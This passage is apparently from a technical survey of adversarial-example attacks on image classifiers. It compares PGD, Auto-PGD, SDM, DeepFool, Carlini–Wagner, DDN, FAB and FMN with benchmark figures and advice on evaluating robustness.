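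Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained networks on FGSM images. The accuracies below, which Mądry and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, show why that was not enough. The three networks have the same architecture and differ only in their training images.

| Training images | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
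| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network did better on FGSM-attacked images than on clean ones, which should make any evaluator suspicious. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation and produces only a narrow range of patterns, so a network can learn to read the label from the perturbation, a problem called label leaking. The network did not learn to resist other perturbations within the budget, and PGD fooled it on every image. At smaller budgets the loss is closer to linear, so FGSM and PGD find similar perturbations, and Mądry and colleagues considered FGSM a reasonable attack to train against.

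PGD training lowered clean accuracy by eight percentage points, and its seven attack steps per weight update make training take about eight times as much computation. It also needs a large network, since some small ones ended up predicting the same class for every image. The last row of the table shows that the network lost another 4.2 points of accuracy when the attack took 20 steps instead of the seven used in training, so an evaluation should not simply reuse the training attack.

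### Is PGD the strongest gradient attack?

The loss of a deep network has many local maxima within the budget, and PGD may stop at any of them. To find out how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a few MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The end points were about as far apart as random points within the budget, so they were different maxima, but their losses were very similar, with no outliers.

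From this they conjectured that no "first-order" attack, meaning one that uses only the gradients of the loss, would find much higher maxima than PGD does. A network that withstands PGD should then withstand every first-order attack. They compared this with cryptography, where security guarantees cover only adversaries with limited computing power. They accepted that isolated higher maxima might exist, but thought these would be hard to find with gradient methods.

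Even if most maxima have similar losses, accuracy can depend on how thoroughly the attacker searches. An adversarially trained MNIST network with ε = 0.3 gave these results for PGD with a step of 0.01:

| Steps | Starting points | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

Part of the gap probably arises because 40 steps of 0.01 cover at most 0.4, while a value that starts at one end of its range must move 0.6 to reach the other.

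### Step size, steps and restarts

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that robust accuracy is sensitive to the attack's settings and implementation details. With PGD, the easiest mistake is to choose too small a step size. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of cybersecurity classifiers that take tabular data instead of images, PGD with a step size of 0.01 was weaker than FGSM and overtook it only when the step size reached about 0.05. The study recommends a step size of ε divided by the number of steps. This lets an input value reach the edge of its budget if its derivative never changes sign, but leaves no extra steps to make up for one in the wrong direction. From a random start, it is safer for the steps to add up to at least 2ε.

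If the steps are too large, the attack keeps jumping over the maximum. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on 43 networks, with and without momentum, which carries part of each move over into the next. A step of ε/4 with momentum was most often the best. But on one CIFAR-10 network, plain PGD reduced accuracy to 66.79% with a step of ε/4 and to 57.31% with 2ε. Croce and Hein suspect that such networks have misleading gradients, so an almost random search works better than following the gradient in small steps. An evaluator who tests only one step size can therefore overestimate a network's robustness.

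*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* reports that, on twelve adversarially robust networks, PGD needed a median of only two or three steps for the images on which it succeeded. Researchers often recommend runs of 1,000 steps because a few images take much longer. Many popular implementations don't check for success during the run, so they keep perturbing images that already fool the network.

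The same study found a way to stop PGD early on images where it will never succeed. With a fixed step size and no momentum, the next move depends only on the current position, so an attack that returns to an earlier position will repeat the same loop forever. Typically, one value keeps stepping over the edge of the budget and getting cut back. Stopping at the first repeat gave exactly the same robust accuracy as running all 1,000 steps. It reduced the number of steps by about 90% or more on eight of the networks, but by less than 2% on two others. The shortcut is safe only if the model is deterministic, since a model with random components can return a different gradient at the same point.

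Cruder ways of saving steps slightly inflate the measured accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) cut the usual 100 steps to 40 and dropped one attack as too weak to matter. Its accuracies were about 0.5% higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard. This makes little difference when every model is evaluated the same way, but the figures aren't directly comparable with leaderboard scores.

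A restart repeats the attack from a new random point, and an image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly after every run. Restarts strengthened the attack on the MNIST network above but add much less on CIFAR. *Stop Walking in Circles!* used the steps saved by cycle detection for more restarts, which lowered robust accuracy by at most about a third of a percentage point.

Two checks catch most bad settings. The first is to plot the loss at every step. If it is still climbing at the end, the attack needs more steps. The second is to double the steps and restarts. If the model's accuracy drops noticeably, the original estimate was too high. Higher accuracy under PGD than under FGSM almost always means something is wrong.

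### Cross-entropy or margin

PGD can climb any loss, and the usual choice, cross-entropy, has two weaknesses. The first shows in its gradient:

∇L = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σᵢ≠ᵧ pᵢ∇zᵢ

When p_y is almost 1, every other pᵢ is almost 0 and both terms nearly vanish. If they round to zero, PGD stalls just as FGSM does.

Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network on which this happened for almost every pixel value. Its clean accuracy was 81.30%, and PGD with cross-entropy reduced it only to 78.94%. When they divided all the logits by a constant, which can't change any prediction, the same attack became far more effective. Plain PGD on the original logits also worked once they replaced cross-entropy with the margin loss, which is the margin with its sign reversed, and this reduced accuracy to about 40%.

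The second weakness is that a high cross-entropy doesn't guarantee a mistake. The loss depends only on p_y, the probability of the correct class, while the prediction also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. With ten classes, the model must be right if p_y is above 1/2 and wrong if it is below 1/10. Between those values, where the loss is between about 0.69 and 2.30, the model can be right or wrong.

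In *SDM*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compare two perturbations of the same image. One lowered the probability of the correct class to 30.25%, a loss of 1.196, but no other class rose above 20.24%, so the network still classified the image correctly. The other left the correct class at 34.74%, a lower loss of 1.057, but fooled the network by raising one wrong class to 57.45%. In their tests on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, PGD reached a higher loss than another attack but failed where the other succeeded on between 1.5% and 3% of images.

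The margin loss avoids this problem because it is positive exactly when the model is wrong. It can still cause numerical problems if a network's logits are extremely large or small.

### Auto-PGD and a loss without a scale

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD so that the evaluator has to choose only the number of steps. It begins with a step size η = 2ε, large enough to carry any value to the edge of its budget, and it adds momentum:

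z = P(xₖ + η · sign(gₖ))

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + 0.75(z − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁))

Here z is the image an ordinary PGD step would give, and P is the projection onto the budget and the pixel range. The update combines three quarters of the ordinary move with a quarter of the previous move.

At fixed checkpoints the algorithm decides whether to halve η. In a run of 100 steps they fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the first stretch is the longest. Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

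- Fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The last checkpoint left the step size unchanged, and the attack has found no new highest loss since then.

After each halving of the step size, the search restarts from the best point found so far. Large early steps explore the full range of perturbations the budget allows, and smaller ones then refine the most promising region. The schedule scales with the total number of steps, so a longer run also spends more steps exploring.

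Croce and Hein paired the algorithm with a new loss, the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

The denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 10 and the next two have 8 and 5. The DLR loss is −2/5 = −0.4. Multiplying all the logits by 100 would leave the loss unchanged. Cross-entropy would fail on the enlarged logits, because the second class would have a probability of around 10⁻⁸⁷, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero.

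A targeted version of the DLR loss puts z_y − z_t in the numerator, for a chosen wrong class t, and adjusts the denominator to match. Croce and Hein run it against the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, this gave a lower robust accuracy than five untargeted runs in 35 of 36 cases. The untargeted loss needs at least three classes, and the targeted version needs at least four.

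### How the conjecture has held up

These experiments allow a direct test of the conjecture that PGD is close to the best gradient attack. The best plain PGD setting left a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues with 44.83% accuracy. Auto-PGD left it with 44.56% using the same loss and 44.28% using the targeted DLR loss. Three years of work on better attacks had lowered accuracy by only about another half a percentage point, which strongly supports the conjecture for the kind of network it came from.

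Across all 43 networks, the choice of loss mattered more than the choice of algorithm. The table gives average robust accuracies, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Switching from PGD to Auto-PGD lowered average accuracy by one or two points, and replacing cross-entropy with another loss lowered it by four or five. A CIFAR-10 defence from 2020 kept an accuracy of 89.48% against Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but switching to the targeted DLR loss reduced it to 0.00%. The change of loss explains most of this drop, not better control of the step size, since plain PGD with the margin loss had already reduced accuracy to 0.54%.

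That network had no adversarial training, and Mądry and colleagues made their prediction about networks trained to withstand PGD. But an adversarially trained version of the same defence showed a similar but smaller gap, at 57.07% with cross-entropy and 43.50% with targeted DLR. The narrow form of the conjecture, that other gradient methods won't find much higher values of the same loss, has held up well, but the broader promise of security against every first-order attack has not, because an attacker can maximise a different loss.

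Published results also differ on how much Auto-PGD improves on PGD. *Stop Walking in Circles!* reports that plain PGD with cross-entropy was often as strong or stronger. On one CIFAR-10 network, it lists an accuracy of 62.02% under PGD and 69.35% under Auto-PGD. However, Croce and Hein measured 61.47% under Auto-PGD on a network with the same name and clean accuracy. The gap of almost eight points between the two Auto-PGD results suggests a difference in set-up rather than a weakness in the algorithm, so this comparison is a poor reason to avoid Auto-PGD.

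### Newer attacks and the limits of one budget

Liu and colleagues designed their attack, SDM, for cases where the loss is high but the model still classifies the image correctly. SDM divides the steps into stages and uses a different loss in each. The first stage only lowers the probability of the correct class. Later stages widen the gap between the strongest wrong class and the correct one, while pushing down the second-ranked class, then the third, and so on. This keeps the probability from spreading over so many wrong classes that none overtakes the correct one. After the last stage, the cycle starts again. A run of 500 steps, for example, has four cycles of five stages, with 25 steps per stage.

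On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, SDM fooled the network on 58.79% of images, compared with 57.28% for Auto-PGD and 56.55% for PGD. The lead was larger on a network trained with a defence called HAT, where SDM reached 52.92%, Auto-PGD 47.66% and PGD 46.91%. Much of that lead again comes from the loss, since an attack that used Carlini and Wagner's loss within the same budget reached 50.63%.

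Auto-PGD was slightly stronger than SDM on CIFAR-10 from ε = 16/255 upwards in Liu and colleagues' results, although they write that SDM came first at every budget. They also found Auto-PGD inadequate with 20 steps or fewer, but they split those steps over five restarts of at most four steps each, and Auto-PGD depends on a long first phase. SDM has more settings than Auto-PGD, and its recommended values come from trial and error. It is worth adding to an evaluation at the usual budgets, but there is not yet a good case for using it alone.

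PGD and its successors are the right choice when the budget is fixed in advance, as in adversarial training or a claim about accuracy at ε = 8/255. Auto-PGD with both cross-entropy and targeted DLR is a sensible default for evaluation, and plain PGD is useful for quick checks. None of these attacks shows how close its result is to the worst case. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) combined several minimum-distance attacks and matched or beat AutoAttack, the standard ensemble that includes Auto-PGD, on 10 of 13 networks under ℓ∞ and 12 of 13 under ℓ2.

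A single budget can also give a misleading ranking, because one model may be more robust at small budgets and another at large ones. When Scionis and colleagues moved the budget ε away from RobustBench's standard values, all ten ImageNet models shifted by at least two places in the ranking under ℓ∞. Under ℓ2, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by five or more. To plot robust accuracy against ε with PGD, an evaluator has to run a new attack for each value of ε.

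## Finding the smallest change that works: DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and their successors

A minimum-distance attack avoids that repetition because it returns a distance for every image. Suppose the ℓ2 distances for five images are 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.3. Robust accuracy is then at most 40% at ε = 0.5 and 20% at ε = 1, and we can count again for any other budget without rerunning the attack. The L-BFGS attack already produced such distances, but too slowly for large datasets. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) replaced its long optimisation with a few geometric steps.

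### DeepFool: the distance to the boundary

Consider a linear classifier with two classes and a single score, f(x) = w·x + b. The sign of the score decides the class, so the decision boundary is the flat surface, or hyperplane, where f(x) = 0. The shortest path to it runs at right angles to the surface, which means along w. The length of that path is |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂, and the step that covers it is

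r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

With w = (3, 4), b = −5, x = (2, 1) and no limit on pixel values, the score is 3×2 + 4×1 − 5 = 5, and ‖w‖₂ is also 5. The step is therefore −(5/25) × (3, 4) = (−0.6, −0.8), which has length 1. It leads to (1.4, 0.2), where the score is 0.

The smallest change depends on the norm. Under ℓ∞ both values can move by the same amount, so the smallest change is 5/(3 + 4), or about 0.71 each. An attacker who can alter only one value should choose the one with the larger weight, which needs a change of 5/4 = 1.25, compared with 5/3, or about 1.67, for the other. In general, the ℓp distance to the boundary is |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

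A deep network has a curved boundary, so DeepFool treats the network as linear at the current point, steps to the boundary of that linear version, and repeats. With a single input variable, this is Newton's method for finding a zero of a function. For f(x) = x² − 1, starting at x = 2, the steps reach 1.25, then 1.025, then 1.0003. They approach the boundary at 1 but never cross it. DeepFool therefore multiplies the total change by 1.02, which here gives about 0.98, past the boundary.

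A network with many classes has many decision boundaries, and DeepFool moves the image toward the one that seems nearest. We write y for the class the network first predicts.

1. Compute all the logits and their input gradients at the current image.
2. For every other class k, compute the gap gₖ = z_y − zₖ and the vector wₖ = ∇zₖ − ∇z_y. The estimated distance to that class is gₖ / ‖wₖ‖₂.
3. Choose the class with the smallest estimate and add the step gₖ · wₖ / ‖wₖ‖₂² to the image.
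4. Repeat until the label changes, then enlarge the total change by 2%.

The nearest boundary is not always the one with the runner-up class. If a class's logit is 1 behind the top logit and its vector has length 1, the estimated distance to its boundary is 1. Another class may be 2 behind with a vector of length 4, which puts its boundary at an estimated distance of only 0.5.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fewer than three steps were usually enough. On GoogLeNet, the average change was 0.19% of the image's ℓ2 length, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. This comparison favors DeepFool, because FGSM had to use one ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. The comparison with L-BFGS is fairer. On one CIFAR-10 network, the average change was 2.3% of the image's length for DeepFool and 2.4% for L-BFGS, but DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image and L-BFGS took more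 than 50.

The DeepFool paper also showed that a poor distance estimate can mislead. After a network was trained further on FGSM images, measuring its robustness with FGSM exaggerated the effect of the training and missed a drop in robustness after the first round, which DeepFool detected.

DeepFool has few settings: the overshoot, a limit on the number of steps and, on datasets with many classes, the number of candidate classes to consider. Its main weakness is that it doesn't minimise the total distance from the original image. Each step takes the shortest route from the current point, not from the original image, and the search stops as soon as the label changes. The perturbations can therefore be much larger than necessary, even when every attack succeeds.

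### The Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack

Carlini and Wagner went back to the idea behind L-BFGS, a weighted sum of size and loss, and examined each part of it. Their ℓ2 attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where f measures how far the network is from predicting a chosen class t:

f(x + δ) = max( highest other logit − z_t, −κ )

The constant κ sets how confidently the network must misclassify the image, and it should be 0 when the aim is the smallest change. Suppose the highest other logit is 4.0 and the target's is 3.2. Then f is 0.8 whether κ is 0 or 0.5, and the attack keeps raising the target's logit relative to the other. Once the logits reach 3.5 and 3.6, the network predicts the target and the difference is −0.1. With κ = 0, f is now 0 and can fall no further, so only the size term still acts, and it pulls the image back towards the original. With κ = 0.5, f is −0.1 and can still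 fall to −0.5, so the attack continues until the target leads by 0.5.

The pixel range needs separate treatment. If the solver clips the image after every step, this upsets methods that use momentum. Carlini and Wagner instead introduce a new variable w (unrelated to the weights above) and write each pixel value as

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the pixel value stays between 0 and 1 however the solver moves w. For example, a w of 0 gives a value of 0.5, and a w of 2 gives 0.98. A value of exactly 0 or 1 would require an infinite w, so implementations add a small offset.

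The full attack has an inner and an outer loop:

1. Choose a starting value of c and set w so that the search begins at the original image.
2. Run Adam, a form of gradient descent that gives each variable its own step size, for up to 10,000 steps. Keep the smallest successful change.
3. If the attack succeeded, lower c. If it failed, raise c.
4. Repeat until the binary search has narrowed c down, and return the smallest change found in any run.

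Here c multiplies the classification term, so the attack should use the *smallest* c that works. In Carlini and Wagner's MNIST test, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but larger values changed the image more. The smallest working c gave a distance within 5% of the best for any c on 70% of images, and within 30% on 98%.

The attack takes a lot of computation. Twenty values of c with 10,000 steps each would require 400,000 forward and backward passes per image. Most of those steps achieve little, since Adam came within 5% of its final result in 1,000 steps 92% of the time. An evaluator with less computation should reduce the number of steps before cutting back the search over c, because the right c differs widely between images. Rerunning a sample of images with the full settings and comparing the distances is enough to show whether the cuts went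 too far.

### Why the attack uses logits

Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f on 1,000 MNIST images. The table gives their results with the tanh variable. The means cover only successful attacks.

| Objective | Random target: success | Mean ℓ2 | Hardest target: success | Mean ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 7.76 |
| Gap between probabilities | 44% | 3.22 | 18% | 2.93 |
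| The same, smoothed | 44% | 3.47 | 17% | 3.09 |
| Target's shortfall below a probability of 0.5 | 55% | 4.03 | 24% | 3.55 |
| Logarithm of the target's probability | 100% | 3.58 | 100% | 6.42 |
| Gap between logits | 100% | 3.47 | 100% | 6.03 |
| The same, smoothed | 100% | 3.53 | 100% | 6.20 |

Some of the worst objectives have the lowest mean distances in the table. The objective based on the gap between probabilities has a mean of 2.93 for the hardest targets because it succeeded on only about 18% of images, the easiest ones. Comparing mean distances can therefore mislead when success rates differ.

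Carlini and Wagner describe cross-entropy as the worst performer. By their own figures it was reliable but inefficient, with changes 25% to 29% larger than the gap between logits produced. (The printed formulas for cross-entropy and for the logarithmic objective contain errors, so anyone who repeats the test should consult the released code.)

Carlini and Wagner trace the poor results to using one constant, c, for the whole search. Near the original image, the target's probability is close to zero and hardly responds to small changes. They measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ there, compared with 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. The search can't start unless c is enormous, but near the boundary that value is about a million times too large. The solver then moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, regardless of the size of the change. Logits, by contrast, change almost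 linearly between an image and its adversarial example, so a single c works throughout.

This explanation suits the objectives that use probabilities directly. It is less convincing for cross-entropy aimed at a target class, because the gradient of that loss is large at the start, when the target's probability is near zero. A likelier problem is that cross-entropy keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the target, so a c even slightly too large moves the image past the boundary. With κ = 0, the logit objective stops falling as soon as the label changes.

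The tanh variable mattered much less. With the logit objective and random targets, ordinary clipping after each step gave a mean distortion of 3.41, slightly better than the 3.47 in the table.

### Rounding to real pixel values

An image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but the solver works with continuous values, so its output must be rounded when saved. Rounding hardly affects FGSM with ε = 0.1, which moves values by about 25 levels, but it can undo a minimal perturbation. An ImageNet photograph at 299×299 pixels has 268,203 values. If a change with an ℓ2 length of 0.32 were spread evenly over them, each would move by only 0.16 of a level, and rounding would restore the original image.

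Real perturbations are uneven, so some of the change survives rounding. Where rounding weakened the attack, Carlini and Wagner searched nearby whole-number images by changing one value at a time, and this search never failed. All their reported success rates are for rounded images. An evaluation that skips rounding may report distances that no image file can reproduce.

### The ℓ∞ version and its shrinking threshold

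Gradient descent works badly if the attack is adapted to ℓ∞ simply by replacing ‖δ‖₂² with ‖δ‖∞. If one value has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49, the penalty applies only to the first. The solver reduces the first change, the second grows, and the two keep alternating as the largest.

Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold τ:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

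The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever the solver finds a solution with all changes below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from that solution. It stops when it can no longer bring every change below τ. Reducing τ from 1 to 8/255 takes 33 steps. The constant c starts very low and doubles until the attack succeeds.

The gain over simpler methods was small. On CIFAR-10 with random targets, the mean ℓ∞ change was 0.013, compared with 0.014 for the basic iterative method run at many values of ε. The iterative method did slightly better on the easiest target, but it did clearly worse on hard targets, where its mean was 0.023 compared with 0.019. An evaluator who needs ℓ∞ distances today has little reason to choose this version over the newer attacks below.

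### The defensive distillation case

Carlini and Wagner built their attacks partly to test defensive distillation, a defence by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues that seemed to stop nearly every attack. It changes the softmax by dividing all logits by a number T, called the temperature. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defence trains a network as follows:

1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
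2. Use it, still at that temperature, to label the training images with probabilities in place of single classes.
3. Train a second network of the same shape on these labels, also at T = 100.
4. Use the second network at T = 1.

On MNIST, the success rate of an earlier attack that changes only a few pixels fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. This looked like strong evidence that the defence worked.

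The cause was numerical. Training divides the logits by 100, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger to compensate. Their average ℓ1 norm rose from 5.8 to 482. When the temperature returns to 1, the logits stay large and push the softmax outputs so close to 0 or 1 that the gradient of the loss rounds to zero. Attacks that follow the gradient then stall, as FGSM and PGD do on other overconfident networks.

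The few-pixel attack also failed when it used logits, but for a different reason. It gives equal weight to changes in every class's logit, even when the class has almost zero probability, and larger logits make this worse. The attack may skip a pixel that would raise the target class's logit because changing it would raise an irrelevant class's logit slightly more.

Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on 100% of images under all three norms they tested. On MNIST, the distance their ℓ2 attack needed was almost uncorrelated with the temperature T (−0.05). L-BFGS also worked again once it used their logit objective. They did not explain why FGSM still failed after they divided the logits by T.

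Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no robustness. Their CIFAR-10 results are slightly more favorable to it, since the mean ℓ2 change needed for a random target rose from 0.33 to 0.60. But 0.60 is still a very small change, so the distilled network is far from the near-immunity that an attack success rate of 0.5% suggested.

Carlini and Wagner also broke defensive distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They raised the confidence parameter κ to make confident adversarial examples on an ordinary network, then tried them on the distilled one. With κ = 40, nearly all of them worked. This control over confidence remains a good reason to use the Carlini–Wagner attack, because most minimum-distance methods stop at the decision boundary and offer no comparable control.

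### How far behind was DeepFool?

Carlini and Wagner reported that their attack needed much smaller changes than DeepFool. On CIFAR-10, its mean ℓ2 change was 0.17 when they used the easiest wrong class for each image, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool. In the untargeted test on ImageNet, the means were 0.32 and 0.91.

Two years later, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) repeated the comparison in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* and found almost no such gap. With the same CIFAR-10 architecture, they got 0.154 for Carlini–Wagner and 0.180 for DeepFool. On ImageNet, DeepFool did better, at 0.380 against 0.469, though it failed on 1.5% of the images. They took their DeepFool code from a public library, while Carlini and Wagner wrote their own, so the implementation may account for much of the difference between the two papers' results.

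DeepFool did much worse on other networks. On an ordinary Wide ResNet, a larger CIFAR-10 network, its mean perturbation was 0.509, compared with 0.134 for Carlini–Wagner. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues, the means were 1.486 and 0.691. DeepFool is therefore useful for a quick first estimate on an ordinary network, but its results are a poor basis for claims about a defended one.

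### DDN: separating direction from size

The search over c is what makes the Carlini–Wagner attack slow. When Rony and colleagues recorded the best c for each MNIST image, the values ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of 65,536. No single guess would suit them all. Their own attack, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), has no c. It uses the gradient only to decide the direction of the perturbation, and sets the length by a simple rule:

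1. Start with δ = 0 and a length of ε = 1.
2. Take a step along the gradient of the cross-entropy, scaled so that the gradient's own size doesn't matter.
3. If the current image already fools the network, reduce ε by 5%. If not, increase it by 5%.
4. Rescale the perturbation to length ε, clip the image to the pixel range and round it to 8 bits.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of steps and return the smallest successful change.

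Near the boundary, the attack alternates between success and failure. One reduction and one increase together multiply ε by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so ε shrinks slowly while the direction keeps improving. The 5% figure suits a run of 100 steps because 100 reductions take ε from 1 to 0.006, about the length of the smallest change an 8-bit image can represent. A shorter run needs a larger percentage to cover the same range.

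Each step takes one gradient, or two passes. Rony and colleagues compared the untargeted attacks on 1,000 images from each dataset:

| Attack | CIFAR-10: gradients | Mean ℓ2 | ImageNet: gradients | Mean ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, full search | 36,009 | 0.154 | 21,309 | 0.469 |
| Carlini–Wagner, at most 100 steps | 91 | 0.173 | 48 | 0.986 |
| DeepFool | 25 | 0.180 | 41 | 0.380 |
| DDN, 100 steps | 100 | 0.150 | 100 | 0.383 |
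| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 0.148 | 1,000 | 0.362 |

On CIFAR-10, DDN found slightly smaller changes in 200 passes than Carlini–Wagner did in about 72,000. On MNIST, Carlini–Wagner's changes were slightly smaller, with a mean size of 1.396 against 1.424 for 1,000 steps of DDN. On the ImageNet images, the full Carlini–Wagner search took over 35 hours, while 100 steps of DDN took less than ten minutes.

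DDN's speed made it practical to train on minimum-distance examples. The CIFAR-10 network that Rony and colleagues trained with DDN kept 67.6% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, while the network by Mądry and colleagues kept 56.1%. The comparison is uneven because Mądry and colleagues trained their network against ℓ∞ attacks.

DDN is a good default for ℓ2 distances, but it works only for that norm. It can also stall on networks such as distilled ones, because the cross-entropy gradient can round to exactly zero, and scaling helps only when the gradient is tiny but nonzero. If success falls below 100%, or if 1,000 steps give much smaller distances than 100 steps, the 100-step run was not good enough.

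### FAB: staying close to the original

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, corrected DeepFool's tendency to drift away from the original image. Like DeepFool, their attack, FAB, treats the network as linear at the current point and finds the nearest boundary. It then projects both the current image and the original onto that boundary and moves to a weighted average of the two projections.

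In the linear example, the original is (2, 1), and its nearest boundary point is (1.4, 0.2), at a distance of 1. Suppose the search has drifted to (3, −0.5), where the score is 2. DeepFool's step would lead to (2.76, −0.82), which is on the boundary but 1.97 from the original. FAB gives the original's projection a weight of up to 0.1 in its usual settings. With a weight of 0.1, the step leads to (2.62, −0.72) instead, which is 1.83 from the original.

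Three further changes improve the result. FAB keeps pixels within the valid range when it projects, whereas DeepFool clips them afterwards. When FAB finds an adversarial example, it moves a tenth of the way back to the original and continues from there, so it can find closer ones. Finally, it searches the straight line between the best adversarial example and the original for the point where the label changes.

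That last search uses the difference between two logits at each end of the line. If the wrong class's logit is 0.2 higher at the adversarial example and 0.8 lower at the original, the two logits should be equal about a fifth of the way back to the original. The printed formula has a plus sign where it needs a minus, and with these numbers it would move the image away from the original.

Each iteration takes two forward passes and one backward pass, so 100 iterations take about 300 passes, and each restart adds about 300 more. The backward pass computes gradients for all the classes, which takes a lot of memory and computation on ImageNet. For such datasets, Croce and Hein recommend a version that considers one wrong class per run.

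On ordinary and adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, FAB's mean ℓ2 changes equalled Carlini–Wagner's or were about 0.01 smaller. The real difference appeared on an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against ℓ∞ attacks. At an ℓ2 budget of 2, its robust accuracy depended almost entirely on the attack:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| DeepFool | 91.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 64.4% |
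| PGD, 100 starts | 57.8% |
| FAB, 1 start | 15.6% |
| FAB, 100 starts | 0.2% |

Croce and Hein attribute this to masked gradients. FAB uses the direction of the gradient but doesn't depend on its size, and it has no step size to set wrongly. Multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change its result. FAB is therefore a useful second check when a network looks surprisingly robust.

PGD is sometimes stronger than FAB, though. On the same MNIST network under ℓ∞ at ε = 0.325, FAB with 100 starts reduced accuracy to 81.3%, while PGD reduced it to 64.7%. PGD was also slightly stronger under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 on a reduced version of ImageNet.

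In *Walking on the Edge*, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) independently developed a similar attack, boundary projection, which reaches the boundary quickly and then moves along it to reduce the distance to the original image. They argue that speed deserves as much attention as distance, since any iterative attack improves with more time.

### FMN: one method for four norms

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extended DDN's idea to the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. Its attack, FMN, is a form of PGD that changes the budget ε at every step.

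Until it finds its first adversarial example, FMN estimates the distance to the boundary with DeepFool's formula and sets ε to match. In the linear example, the first ε would be 1 under ℓ2, 0.71 under ℓ∞ and 1.25 under ℓ1. After that, it adjusts ε much as DDN does. It reduces ε by a small percentage after each success, or to the smallest successful distance so far if that is lower, and increases it by the same percentage after each failure. The percentage falls during the run, so the oscillations around the boundary get smaller.

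Once ε is set, FMN takes a gradient step to lower the margin, then projects the perturbation onto the ε budget. This projection changes the perturbation only if it exceeds the budget, whereas DDN always rescales it to a length of exactly ε. According to Pintor and colleagues, always rescaling makes it hard to explore the surrounding space, especially under norms that favour changing few values. FMN also uses logits where DDN uses cross-entropy, so an overconfident softmax doesn't stop its progress.

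The attack can start from an image of another class instead of the original. It then searches the line between the two images for the decision boundary and moves closer to the original from there. This is worth trying if the gradient at the original image is zero.

Pintor and colleagues tested FMN on seven MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, six of them trained to be robust. They gave every attack at least 1,000 forward passes and tuned the settings of each. FMN found smaller changes than earlier attacks under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞, and did about as well as the best of them under ℓ2. The number of steps and the final step size matter most, since the search settles near a good solution only if the last steps are small. *HO-FMN* (2024) chooses the settings automatically and starts with no limit on ε, so that the first steps can explore freely.

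### Recent successors

By 2026, work on adaptive budgets and work on penalties had largely converged on attacks that adjust themselves during a single run. Scionis and colleagues turned Auto-PGD into a minimum-distance attack called APGDmin. It keeps Auto-PGD's updates but gives each image its own budget, which shrinks after a success and grows after a failure, much as in FMN. The step size shrinks and grows with the budget. When the attack halves its step size at a checkpoint, it restarts from the best adversarial example so far.

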